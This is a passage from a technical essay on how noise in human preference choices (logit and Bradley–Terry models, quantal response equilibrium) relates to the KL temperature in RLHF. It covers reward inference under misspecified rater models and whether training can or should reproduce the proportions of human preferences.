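E[Σ_i P(i)·r_i − s·KL(P‖P⁰)],

where E is the average over the rewards that the options might turn out to have. This is the KL-regularised objective, with P⁰ as the reference and s as the temperature, and so the best strategy is

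P(i) = P⁰(i)·exp(r_i/s) / Σ_j P⁰(j)·exp(r_j/s).

If nothing distinguishes the options beforehand, P⁰ is uniform and the formula reduces to the ordinary logit rule. P⁰ is part of the person's strategy, unlike a reference model. An option that looks worse than another in every possible case gets zero weight.

The weights also resolve an old objection to the logit rule, under which the odds between two options never depend on what else is available. Suppose a traveller is indifferent between a train and a red bus and takes each half the time. If the company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical, the logit rule gives each vehicle a third, so the share of bus trips rises from a half to two thirds. In Matějka and McKay's model, a traveller who knows that the buses are the same ignores the duplicate, and the two buses share the weight that one had before. A reference model has a similar effect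 when it splits the probability of an answer among several paraphrases.

The two derivations also have different implications for s. If s measures the effort that attention requires, it should rise when replies take longer to check, and people should make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. A third possibility is that the randomness reflects differences in taste among raters. If 73% of choices go to one reply, each rater may be 73% likely to pick it, or 73% of raters may always prefer it, and the pooled counts would be the same either way.

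### Two options: Bradley–Terry

With two options, dividing the top and bottom of the logit rule by exp(r(a)/s) gives

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))/s)) = σ((r(a) − r(b))/s),

where σ is the logistic function. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, before Luce's general rule. It is the usual model for preference labels, where a rater reads two replies and marks the better one. A reply with an advantage of s wins 73% of comparisons, one with an advantage of 2s wins 88%, and one with an advantage of 3s wins 95%. Ziegler and colleagues, whose GPT-2 experiments introduced the adaptive KL controller, asked people for the best of four continuations and used the four-option version.

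Researchers who predict people's actions often call the same rule Boltzmann rationality. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, apply it to whole sequences of actions, as Ziebart and colleagues did to taxi routes, and multiply the total reward by the rationality coefficient, 1/s. They illustrate a weakness of the rule with someone who walks to work by a slightly overlong route four days in a row. The rule treats each day's error as independent, so it still predicts the shortest route for the fifth day. A rater who always favours longer replies also violates the assumption that errors are independent.

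### Games between people who make errors

In a game, the value of an option depends on what the other players do, and they make errors too. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) extends the choice rule to this case. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player's choice probabilities follow from the expected payoffs of the options, given the other players' actual choice probabilities. Players make errors, but they correctly anticipate how often the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, players choose only options that are best against what the others do. Economists call 1/s the precision and usually write it λ.

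One of the games that McKelvey and Palfrey analysed came from an experiment by Jack Ochs. Two players, Row and Column, each pick a first or a second option. If both pick the first, Row earns 1.114 cents, and if both pick the second, Row earns 0.279 cents. If their picks differ, Column earns 1.114 cents. (The amounts are in 1982 US cents.) Let p be the probability that Row picks the first option and q the probability that Column does. The equilibrium solves

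p = σ((1.114·q − 0.279·(1 − q))/s)

q = σ((1.114·(1 − p) − 1.114·p)/s).

Turocy (2016) computed the solutions for precisions of 1.5 and 3.3 in *Doing statistical game theory*. The row for 10 comes from solving the same equations.

| Precision (1/s, per cent of money) | Row picks first, p | Column picks first, q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random play) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| 3.3 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
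| 10 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| infinite (Nash equilibrium) | 0.50 | 0.20 |

At moderate precision, the large payoff draws Row to the first option, and Column partly avoids it in response. At the Nash equilibrium, Row has to play 50:50 to keep Column indifferent, however large Row's own payoff is. Real players do respond to their own payoffs, as the model predicts at moderate precision, and this is one of the main reasons economists took it up.

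### Which equilibrium the path reaches

Many games have several Nash equilibria. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that, in almost every game, the logit version picks out one of them as the errors shrink to zero. Starting from random play and following the solution as precision rises leads to that equilibrium.

In one of Goeree and colleagues' examples, two players choose between high and low effort. Choosing high effort costs an extra 0.4 and brings in an extra 1 only if the other player also chooses it. If the other player chooses high effort with probability p, high effort is worth p − 0.4 more than low effort. The game has three Nash equilibria, at p = 0, 0.4 and 1. Against an opponent who chooses at random, high effort is worth 0.1 more, so p rises from 0.5 as precision increases from 0. It reaches 0.60 at a precision of 2 and 0.94 at a precision of 5, and then approaches 1. At a precision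 of 10 there are two other solutions, near 0.02 and 0.33, but the path that starts from random play does not reach them.

Adding a third player reverses the outcome. Extra effort now helps only if both other players make it too, so its advantage is p² − 0.4. This is negative at p = 0.5, so the path leads to low effort. In these symmetric games, the selected equilibrium is the one whose option does better against opponents who choose at random, even if everyone would get a higher payoff at the other equilibrium. *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* derives which equilibrium is selected in coordination games with two players and two options each.

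### Estimating precision in the laboratory

Experimenters estimate precision by maximum likelihood, which means finding the value that makes the observed choices most probable. Turocy repeated McKelvey and Palfrey's estimates for the Ochs game and obtained the same precisions. He then compared them with estimates from a second method, which computes what each option would have earned against the opponents' actual choices and fits the logit rule to those payoffs.

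| Rounds | Row picked first | Column picked first | Precision, equilibrium method | Precision, payoff method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7% | 36.6% | 1.85 | 1.01 |
| 17–32 | 57.3% | 39.3% | 1.57 | 1.52 |
| 33–48 | 61.0% | 30.2% | 3.31 | 3.34 |
| 49–52 | 45.5% | 28.5% | effectively infinite | 0 |

We expect precision to rise with experience, since players who have seen more outcomes can judge their options better. The estimates broadly fit this up to round 48, but for the last four rounds one method gives an estimate of perfect play and the other gives pure chance. In those rounds the first option would have earned more for both players, 0.32 against 0.20 cents for Row and 0.61 against 0.51 for Column, yet both picked it less than half the time. No positive precision fits that pattern, so the payoff method returns zero. The equilibrium method returns infinity because, of all the points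 on the equilibrium path, the Nash equilibrium fits these frequencies best. The infinite estimate therefore doesn't show that players had learned to play perfectly.

Estimates from small samples are also very uncertain. Turocy simulated 50 plays of the game with a true precision of 1.5 and repeated this 100 times. The equilibrium method's estimates were right on average, but half of them fell outside 1.05 to 1.88, and the highest was 5.2.

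The same precision sometimes works for more than one game. Goeree and colleagues used a value of 0.4 for two games run by Russell Cooper and co-workers. In a prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating always earns less than defecting, the model predicts cooperation 22% of the time, and players cooperated 20–25% of the time. In the other game, two players have to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. The model predicts that they choose their less favoured option about 40% of the time. They chose it 37% of the time, whereas the Nash equilibrium predicts 25%. Goeree and colleagues warn against expecting this in general, and other researchers have found that a single precision predicts poorly across games.

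The size of the payoffs also affects s. If s were fixed, raising every payoff a hundredfold would almost eliminate errors. Susan Laury and Charles Holt raised payoffs from several dollars to several hundred and found that choices stayed about as random as before. It seems safer to treat s as depending on the person, the task and the stakes than as a fixed trait.

### Can the model fit anything?

A good fit is less impressive if the model could have fitted any data. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved that quantal response equilibrium has this problem when researchers can choose the error distribution freely. For any finite game and any choice frequencies strictly between 0 and 1, some distribution of errors with mean zero makes those frequencies an equilibrium. This remains true if the model requires the errors either to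 be independent across options or to all have the same distribution, but not both.

*Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) shows that a person can pick the worse of two options most of the time even if their errors in judging each option average zero. Suppose the options are worth 1 and 2, and the person judges the second exactly but misjudges the first by +2 with probability 0.9 and by −18 with probability 0.1. These errors average zero, but 90% of the time the first option seems to be worth 3, so the person picks it over the better one.

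A regular quantal response equilibrium restricts the choice probabilities directly. Every option has some chance of being chosen, and the probabilities vary smoothly with the payoffs. Raising one option's payoff, with the others unchanged, must raise its probability, and a better option must be more likely than a worse one. The logit rule meets all these conditions, as does any model whose errors are interchangeable between options.

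How much this rules out depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, any cooperation rate below 50% passes. In a game much like Ochs's, where one of Row's winning outcomes pays 9 and the other pays 1, only a sixth of all possible pairs of choice frequencies pass. The two groups partly agree. Haile and colleagues had said that their theorem was no criticism of the concept itself, and they list the regular version among the promising ways to test it.

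More ordinary errors can also break the last condition. Suppose people choose among three options worth 1, 2 and 3. They judge the options worth 2 and 3 almost exactly, but judge the option worth 1 with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 10. They will pick the worst option 42% of the time and the middle one almost never. If they choose only between the options worth 1 and 2, they will pick the better one 54% of the time. This is a reason to ask raters to compare replies in pairs when some replies are much harder to judge than others.

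### Choices determine only r/s

Ochs's experimenters knew the payoffs in cents, so an estimate of s in cents had a clear meaning. But because nobody knows the reward of a reply in advance, we can't separate the reward from the noise.

Suppose the three replies from the first section have rewards of 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. If s = 1, raters prefer C to A in 88% of comparisons and C to B in 73%. Doubling the rewards to 0, 2 and 4 and doubling s to 2 gives the same percentages, because each reward gap divided by s is unchanged. More labels can't show which version is right, because both give the same probability to every possible set of labels. The problem arises under any rule, not only the logit rule, in which the choice probability depends on (r(a) − r(b))/s. Matějka and McKay's version has it too.

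Developers usually deal with this by setting s to 1, so the reward model learns r/s. The scale of the learned reward then depends on the raters. Suppose a second group is noisier and prefers C to A only 73% of the time. The learned gap between C and A falls from 2 to 1, though the replies haven't changed. If the developer keeps β at 0.5, training now multiplies the odds of C over A by e² ≈ 7.4 instead of e⁴ ≈ 55.

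We can conclude that the second group's s is twice as large only if we assume that both groups have the same rewards. The second group may instead have the same s and care half as much about the difference. To tell these cases apart, we need information from outside the labels, such as how much a given amount of money is worth to the raters.

### Choice noise does not determine β

The temperature β is a developer's decision about what to build, while s describes the noise in people's choices. The similarity between the logit rule and the target distribution therefore doesn't mean that the noise in the labels should set β. The labels do supply a unit, since when β equals s, an advantage big enough to win 73% of comparisons multiplies the reference odds by e. The developer still has to choose how many of those units to use.

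In the earlier example, raters prefer C to A 88% of the time. One developer may regard the other 12% of choices as mistakes and want a model that nearly always gives C, which calls for a low β. Another may think those choices came from people whom A suits better and want the model to give A about as often as people choose it, which calls for β = s if the reference is uniform. The developers disagree about what the minority choices mean, even though they have the same labels and the same estimate of r/s.

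## What happens when the assumed noise in human choices is wrong?

Reward inference means fitting a reward to people's choices. A program assumes a rule that links rewards to choices, usually the logit rule, and looks for the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. Choices determine only r/s, so the program must also assume a value for s, usually 1.

If the reward's scale can adjust, assuming the wrong noise level s does little harm. Assuming half the true noise just halves every fitted reward. Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that multiplying a reward by a positive constant never changes which of two policies is better. With a KL penalty, halving β as well restores the intended target.

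Assuming the wrong amount of noise in human choices does more harm when something else fixes the scale of the reward, such as a prior belief about the reward, a short list of candidate rewards, or a second source of feedback with its own noise.

### One mistake in ten choices

Suppose a program starts by assigning equal probability to two candidate rewards. Under the first, an accurate reply is worth 1 more than an inaccurate one. Under the second, accuracy makes no difference. The first reward is the correct one, and the rater's choice noise is 0.5, so the rater picks the accurate reply 88% of the time. In ten comparisons, the rater picks the accurate reply nine times and the inaccurate one once.

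The first candidate gives these choices a probability of σ(1/s)⁹·σ(−1/s). The second gives them (1/2)¹⁰, whatever s is. Bayes' rule compares the two.

| Assumed s | Odds after ten choices |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.1 to 1 for the correct reward |
| 0.5 (true value) | 39 to 1 for the correct reward |
| 0.1 | 22 to 1 for the wrong reward |
| 0.05 | 470,000 to 1 for the wrong reward |

If the program assumes ten times too much noise, it still favors the right reward, but only weakly. If it assumes ten times too little, it assigns almost all probability to the wrong one. An accurate choice can at most double the odds for the first candidate, because the second gives that choice a probability of one half. A mistake divides the odds by about exp(1/s)/2, where s is the assumed noise, and this factor grows without limit as s approaches zero. At s = 0.05, nine accurate choices multiply the odds by 512, and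 the single mistake divides them by about 240 million.

### Overestimating people's reliability

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues found the same asymmetry in simulations in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022). Their program inferred the reward for each of four tile colours in a 10-by-10 grid. They fixed the overall size of the rewards, so a wrong rationality coefficient (1/s) could not simply rescale them. The simulated person gave demonstrations by steering across the grid, compared pairs of routes, or chose when to stop a moving robot.

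One version of the program used a default coefficient of 1, another estimated the coefficient from 20 pieces of feedback on known rewards, and a third used the true value. Each then inferred a new reward from five pieces of feedback. When the person was much noisier than the default implied, the version with the estimated coefficient did far better than the default version and about as well as the one with the true value. All three chose about equally good routes when the person was more reliable than the default implied.

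Ghosal and colleagues explain this with a bound. If a person picks option c when a better option c* was available, the probability of that choice under the true reward r* is at most

exp(−(r*(c*) − r*(c))/s).

Each mistake therefore lowers the likelihood of the true reward by a factor that grows exponentially with the assumed coefficient. They also argue that if the person never errs, the true reward is a best fit at any coefficient, but at any finite coefficient a candidate with wider gaps between the options' rewards fits error-free choices even better. This is harmless if the candidate ranks the options in the same order as the true reward.

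They then tested seven people, each of whom gave demonstrations and comparisons for five known rewards. The demonstrations were deliberately difficult, with slippery controls and six time steps per second. Fitting the coefficient improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The clearest gain came when the program could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). With only seven participants, the study is a modest check on the simulations.

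Underestimating people's reliability also made the inferred reward values less accurate in simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, even where the routes stayed good. It can also lead a program to request the wrong kind of feedback. Comparisons are more informative than demonstrations when people's choices are noisy and less informative when they are reliable, so a program that underestimates the reliability of someone's comparisons may request too few of them.

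The advice to err on the low side doesn't apply directly to language models. Their reward scale usually isn't fixed in advance, so assuming a noise scale of s = 2 when the true value is 1 doubles every fitted reward. If β stays the same, the target distribution becomes sharper.

### When the choice rule has the wrong shape

People may not follow the logit rule at any value of s. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how much a small error in the assumed rule can distort the inferred reward. Their worst case applies to continuous actions. For any assumed model and any set of observed actions, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, in every situation and under every reward, but whose inferred reward has a squared error of more than half the largest possible value.

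In one example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether the reward favours high or low numbers. A program that observes the single action 1 infers that θ is close to 1. The person's θ is actually close to 0, but the person greatly overrates actions in a tiny interval next to 1. If this overrating multiplies the probability density by a billion within a trillionth of 1, the person's behaviour differs from the logit model by only about 0.01 nats.

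Such a person would choose from that interval about once in 1,700 times, so only very bad luck would put such a choice in the program's data. The construction extends to larger data sets only by placing a similar spike at every observed action. Hong and colleagues consider it unlikely in practice.

They also give a condition under which the error stays proportionate. The log-probability of each action must curve downwards in θ, at a rate of at least some constant c. The expected squared error in θ is then at most

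(2/c)·KL(person‖model),

where the divergence compares the person's choices with the model's predictions under the true reward, averaged over the situations that the person encounters.

With unlimited data, the fitted θ gives the observed choices the highest average log-probability that the model can reach. Because of the curvature, the average log-probability at a true θ a distance d away is at least c·d²/2 below that peak. It is also below that of a perfect description of the person by exactly the KL divergence, and the peak can't be higher than a perfect description. So c·d²/2 is at most the KL divergence.

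For a pairwise comparison, the curvature in the reward gap is p(1 − p)/s², where p is the predicted probability of choosing the better option and s is the assumed noise scale. With a gap of 1, this is 0.42 at s = 0.5 and less than a millionth at s = 0.05. The guarantee is therefore very weak for a model that assumes near-perfect choices.

The condition can fail in ordinary problems too. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which going up is best when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between. Still, they found no sudden jumps in the error in their experiments. They simulated people who planned too short-sightedly or underestimated how often a move would go astray. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, where players tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. As the assumed model moved closer to the players' actual behaviour, the error in the inferred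 landing site shrank steadily. However, each experiment had only one unknown reward parameter, so surprises were less likely than they would be with a reward model for text.

Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They derived necessary and sufficient conditions for the error to stay below a given threshold, and concluded that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. The optimistic result depends on the curvature condition, which nobody can check for real people without already knowing a good deal about how they choose.

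### Errors that point the same way

Random errors tend to cancel as choices accumulate, but systematic errors do not. Suppose raters add a bonus h(y) to every reply, perhaps because they are impressed by length. They then choose a over b with probability

σ((r(a) + h(a) − r(b) − h(b))/s).

The fitted reward approaches r + h as labels accumulate. Changing s rescales this sum but can't separate r from h, so collecting more labels only reduces the uncertainty around the wrong reward.

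*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) measured the harm from ignoring such errors. It simulated people who were short-sighted, overoptimistic, too sensitive to losses, or irrational in other ways, and used a program to infer the reward from their behaviour. When the program had a correct model of the person's errors, irrationality did limited damage to the inference and often improved it. When the program used a model of Boltzmann choice (the logit rule applied to actions) instead, inference became much worse, and the harm from this assumption was far larger than the differences between kinds of irrationality. In some cases the program's prior was more accurate than what it inferred from the behaviour.

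One simulated walker can see only a few steps ahead and heads for a small nearby reward because a larger one is out of sight. The Boltzmann model can explain this route only if the two rewards are nearly equal.

Chan and colleagues used a fixed coefficient of 10, so overestimated reliability may account for some of the damage. Ghosal and colleagues fitted the coefficient to simulated people who were short-sighted and overly focused on the most intense moment of an experience. Fitting reduced regret from 0.37 with the default to 0.11, on a scale where 0 matches knowing the reward and 1 matches acting at random. A program with an exact model of the biases reached 0.05. But fitting brought no improvement for overoptimistic people. The best coefficient varied widely from one reward to another, so an estimate made with known rewards didn't transfer to new ones.

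People's errors can reveal how strongly they prefer one option to another. Someone who always picks the better option reveals which one it is, but not how much better it is. Boltzmann choosers err less often as the gap between options grows, so their error rate reveals its size. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) extends this point to people who are still learning and whose average loss from mistakes shrinks to zero. Without a further assumption such as Boltzmann choice, their behaviour generally reveals only the preferred action in each situation.

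In a driving simulation by Chan and colleagues, a far-sighted driver merged in much the same way under all four candidate rewards, which gave the program inferring the reward only 0.004 nats of information. A short-sighted driver left the road to overtake when the reward put enough weight on speed, which gave the program 0.70 nats, about half of what it needed to identify the reward. The program needs a reasonable model of the driver's error to use this information, but not an exact one. Knowing the kind of irrationality but not its strength was often enough to do better than assuming Boltzmann-rational choices.

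### Choosing a habit

Laidlaw and Dragan, whose commuter keeps taking a slightly overlong route, model people as choosing a whole policy at once. A policy π, in effect a set of habits, has probability proportional to

exp(J(π)/s),

where J(π) is its expected total reward. Good habits are more likely than bad ones, but a person who has a bad habit keeps it. Each observed action updates the probabilities of the possible policies, so after a few days the model predicts that the commuter will take the long route again. For reward inference, the attraction is that ten repetitions of one bad habit need not count as ten separate mistakes.

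Laidlaw and Dragan tested the habit model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a two-player cooking game. Boltzmann rationality predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing, while the habit model did nearly as well as a program that had learned to imitate people from much more data. Part of the gap came from moments when players stood still. Boltzmann rationality improved when these were excluded, but it was still worse than the other two. The reward in this game is known, and they left the harder problem of inferring an unknown reward to future work.

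### A different coefficient for each comparison

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, keep the logit rule but give every comparison its own rationality coefficient. A language model acting as judge reads the question, the two answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The coefficient is then

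w = σ(k·(t − D)),

where t is a threshold and k sets how sharply the coefficient falls around it. In their main experiment, t was 0.4 and k was 30. A choice with D = 0.3 gets a coefficient of 0.95, and one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05, so the formula comes close to a switch that turns suspicious labels off.

Horter and colleagues built their training data from questions designed to provoke biases such as anchoring, where people rely too heavily on the first thing they learn. They kept one sound and one biased answer to each question, and simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. They fitted a reward model to these preferences, used it to train a small language model, Mistral-7B, and tested the language model on 2,900 new questions covering 29 kinds of bias.

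The language model gave the sound answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training. When the coefficient was random or fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1, it did so less than 2% of the time. The gain persisted at other proportions of biased labels.

| Sound to biased labels | Sound answers, coefficient fixed at 1 | Sound answers, coefficient varied |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1:3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
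| 1:5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The logit rule explains why no fixed coefficient helped. If the biased answer wins three comparisons in four, a reward model with a coefficient of 1 gives it an advantage of log 3 ≈ 1.1. A coefficient of 0.1 raises that advantage to 11, so the model still favours the biased answer. Training then used a temperature β of 0.04, at which even an advantage of 1.1 multiplies the odds by about e²⁷. If the coefficient is instead 0.95 for the sound choice and 0.05 for each of the three biased ones, the best fit favours the sound answer by about 2.6.

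The judge has to assess the choice as well as the question, because a question that tempts people into error is still informative when the rater resists. On a smaller set of questions, 9.4% of answers were sound when the judge considered only whether the question invited bias, no better than with a fixed coefficient, and 54.6% were sound when it considered only the chosen answer.

The benefit depends almost entirely on how well the judge recognises the bias. Compared with the fixed coefficient, the share of sound answers rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four where it was close to guessing. The method also needs some correct answers in advance to choose k and t. The main experiment also used correct answers to correct the judge on kinds of bias that it tended to get backwards.

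The biggest gap in the evidence is that no human raters took part. The researchers simulated known kinds of error, and every question had an answer they could treat as sound. Most preferences about tone, length or style have no such answer. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism when a language model decides which of people's stated preferences to discount.

### What a single noise parameter can absorb

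One value of s is enough when errors are independent and depend on the reward gap in the same way for every rater and comparison. If the rule has the right shape and the reward's scale is free, a wrong value of s only rescales the reward, and changing β can compensate.

Differences in reliability between raters are harder to correct for. Suppose half of the raters have s = 0.5 and the other half have s = 2. Together, they pick the better reply 75% of the time when the gap is 1 and 94% of the time when it is 4. A single logit rule fitted to those percentages makes the second gap 2.5 times as large as the first, instead of 4 times. The replies stay in the right order, but the target distribution depends on the sizes of the gaps, and no single β corrects both gaps.

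A shared bias such as h can reverse the order. A higher assumed s may limit the damage when data are scarce, because it keeps the program closer to its prior. This protection fades with plenty of data. Removing the bias requires information about the direction of the error, which s does not contain.

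## Which temperature reproduces the proportions of human preferences?

If 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, a model can always give A, or it can give each answer as often as people would choose it. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the second approach preference matching. It requires the model to follow the logit rule, so the target distribution must have a uniform reference and β equal to the choice noise, s.

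Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60:40 preference for A over B means A's reward exceeds B's by s·log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41s. The target therefore multiplies the reference odds of A over B by 1.5^(s/β).

| β | Uniform reference | Reference gives A 80% | Reference gives A 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2s | 55:45 | 83:17 | 23:77 |
| s | 60:40 | 86:14 | 27:73 |
| s/5 | 88:12 | 97:3 | 65:35 |
| s/10 | 98:2 | above 99:1 | 94:6 |

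Setting β = s gives 60:40 only if the reference is uniform. If the reference produces A 20% of the time, β ≈ s/4.4 happens to give this split. If it produces A 80% of the time, no temperature does, because reward training can only move the model further towards A.

Developers rarely work near β = s. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives typical β values of 0.01 to 0.1, with s = 1. At β = 0.1, an 80:20 preference becomes a 99.9999% probability of the majority answer.

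### A penalty that gives matching

Xiao and colleagues looked for a penalty that would produce matching whatever the reference. Suppose that training maximises Σ q_i·(r_i + R(q_i)), where q_i is the probability of output i and R is an unknown function of it, and set s = 1. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one output to another can't improve the sum, so

r_i + R(q_i) + q_i·R′(q_i) = constant.

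Matching requires r_i = log q_i + constant. Substituting this gives

R(q) + q·R′(q) = −log q + constant.

The left side is the derivative of q·R(q). Integrating and dividing by q,

R(q) = −log q + C₁ + C₂/q.

The last two terms average to constants, so they don't affect the optimum. The average of −log q is the entropy, so the result is the objective of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, with the entropy coefficient fixed at s. Xiao and colleagues also show that replacing the KL divergence with another measure from the same family doesn't remove the influence of the reference.

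Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme form of the reference model's influence. If the reference model gives one of two answers almost no probability relative to the other, the KL-regularised target almost never produces that answer, even if many people prefer it. (The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) uses the term for training without any KL penalty, where the model always gives the answer with the highest reward.) When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of replies from their reference model, Llama-2-7B, it usually put nearly all of the pair's probability on one reply, while the reward model's preferences were much more even.

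They suspect length is partly responsible. If each token has a probability of about 0.5, ten extra tokens make a reply about 1,000 times less probable. But a longer reply can also express the same view in many more ways, so these figures probably overstate how often whole opinions disappear.

### What happened in training

The entropy bonus, like any uniform reference, again allows gibberish. With the small model OPT-1.3B, the plain form of matching produced unnatural text. The text's perplexity, the inverse of the typical probability that a model gives each token, was about 2,340, compared with 7 under the KL penalty.

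Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy term only to text whose reference probability exceeds a threshold, and keep the KL penalty for the rest. They prove that the optimum then matches preferences among the replies above the threshold. Their experiments used thresholds of 0.1 to 0.5. Few complete replies could be that probable, so the thresholds presumably applied to single tokens, a case the proof doesn't directly cover.

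To measure matching, they sampled two replies to each prompt and computed the KL divergence from the trained model's split between them to the reward model's split. For Llama-2-7B, the average fell from 2.23 nats with the KL penalty to 1.57 with the new penalty. For OPT-1.3B, it fell from 1.16 to 0.68 at best. Matching improved but was still far off, since a model that always gives a reply the reward model would choose 21% of the time also has a divergence of 1.57. In the same Llama run, replies grew from 108 to 254 tokens and entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, although the method was meant to preserve variety. These results also measure agreement with the reward model rather than with people.

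Slocum and colleagues keep the KL penalty and add an entropy bonus, which flattens the reference instead of removing it. If α is the total weight on entropy, including the β already in the KL penalty, the target is proportional to π_ref^(β/α)·exp(r/α). With α = s and β = s/10, the 80:20 reference in the table gives 63:37 and the 20:80 reference gives 57:43. In their Mistral-7B experiments, the best results lay between the standard setting, α = β, and the matching one, α = s. Beyond that, text quality declined.

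### Error or disagreement

Matching reproduces people's choices, including their mistakes. The same 60:40 split can come from very different populations.

| People who prefer A | Each person's error rate | Choices of A | Same choice when asked twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| 70% | 25% | 60% | 63% |
| 100% | 40% | 60% | 52% |

A reward model learns only from the third column. With a uniform reference, β = s gives a 60:40 split in every row. To match people's actual preferences, β would have to be s in the first row, about 0.48s in the second, and near zero in the third. Because the mix of error and disagreement varies between questions, no single β works for every question.

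Asking the same people twice would help to separate mistakes from minority views, as the last column shows, but only if their second answers are independent of their first. Someone who repeats a mistake looks like someone with a firm minority view. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% rate of disagreement between raters in the preference data they used, and other researchers attribute much of that disagreement to random error. Slocum's team suggests this may be why full matching did worse than a lower temperature, which acts like a majority vote.

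A further problem with three or more answers is that pairwise comparisons may not show how many people favour each one. Suppose half of a population ranks the answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pairwise comparison then splits 50:50, as it would if all six possible rankings were equally common. Yet B is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of a third of people in the second.

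Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, prove that exact proportionality is impossible in general. With M answers, no method that learns from pairwise comparisons can guarantee every group's favourite more than 2/M of its proportional share. Their own method gives each answer a probability proportional to its lowest win rate against any other answer, which is an upper limit on the share of people whose favourite it is. With two answers, these probabilities match the shares exactly.

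In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the proportional model gave every group's favourite at least 49% of its proportional share, while ordinary reward training left some groups with nothing. But the proportional model's recommendations did substantially worse against a randomly chosen film, beating it 60% of the time, compared with 78% for reward training.

### How well does training serve people on average?

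Preference matching is one standard for a model that serves people who disagree. Another is how much the average person values its answers. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define a method's distortion as the highest average value that any model could achieve, divided by the average value that the method achieves, in the worst case over populations. Each person values each answer between 0 and 1 and makes Bradley–Terry choices with noise s. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

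(1/(2s))·(1 + e^(−1/s))/(1 − e^(−1/s)),

even with unlimited data. This is 1.08 at s = 1 and 5.0 at s = 0.1. At s ≈ 0.22, where people choose a worthless answer over a perfect one 1% of the time, it is 2.34.

This is because choices understate strong preferences. Suppose that s ≈ 0.22 and that 19% of people value answer A at 1 and all others at 0, while 81% value A at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The average value of A is 0.19, and that of every other answer is 0.08. But when A is compared with another answer, someone in the minority chooses A 99% of the time and someone in the majority chooses it 39% of the time, so A wins half of its comparisons. The other answers also tie with one another, so the data don't distinguish A from the rest.

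The bound improves toward 1 as choices get noisier, because a perfectly reliable choice doesn't show how strong the preference is. With more noise, though, a method needs many more comparisons to approach the bound.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound under any KL limit. It uses no reward, and looks for a distribution of answers that no other allowed distribution beats in head-to-head comparisons. Without a KL limit, reward-based training has a distortion of at least about 1/s when s is small, which is twice the optimum. With a limit, its distortion can grow exponentially in 1/s.

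Gölz and colleagues show how this can happen in an example with three answers. With s = 0.1, suppose that nearly everyone values A at 0.1, B at 0 and C at 1, but one person in 5,000 values B at 1 and both A and C at 0. Raters mostly compare A or B with C. Both nearly always lose, but the minority gives B slightly more wins, so B gets a higher fitted reward than A. If the reference model almost never produces C, a limited KL budget lets training do little except shift probability from A to B. The model then gives B, which is worth 500 times less than A on average, even though A would win 73% of direct comparisons with B.

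Lowering β only makes this worse, since the rewards are in the wrong order. But the example depends on raters comparing answers very different from those the reference produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly reward training can do when the comparisons come from the reference.

Nash learning doesn't reproduce the proportions of human preferences either. If 60% of people prefer A to B and 40% prefer B to A, it always gives A. It mixes answers when none beats all the others, as when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a pattern that no single reward can represent. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, prove that no other smooth function of the preference rates, used as the game's payoff, can guarantee that the proportions match.

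### Proportional answers or the best answer?

Matching the proportions of human preferences can satisfy fewer people than always giving the majority's answer. Suppose 60% of users want only A and 40% want only B. A model that always answers A satisfies 60% of them. A matching model answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, regardless of who is asking, so it satisfies 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% on average. A model with information about which answer each user wants could satisfy everyone.

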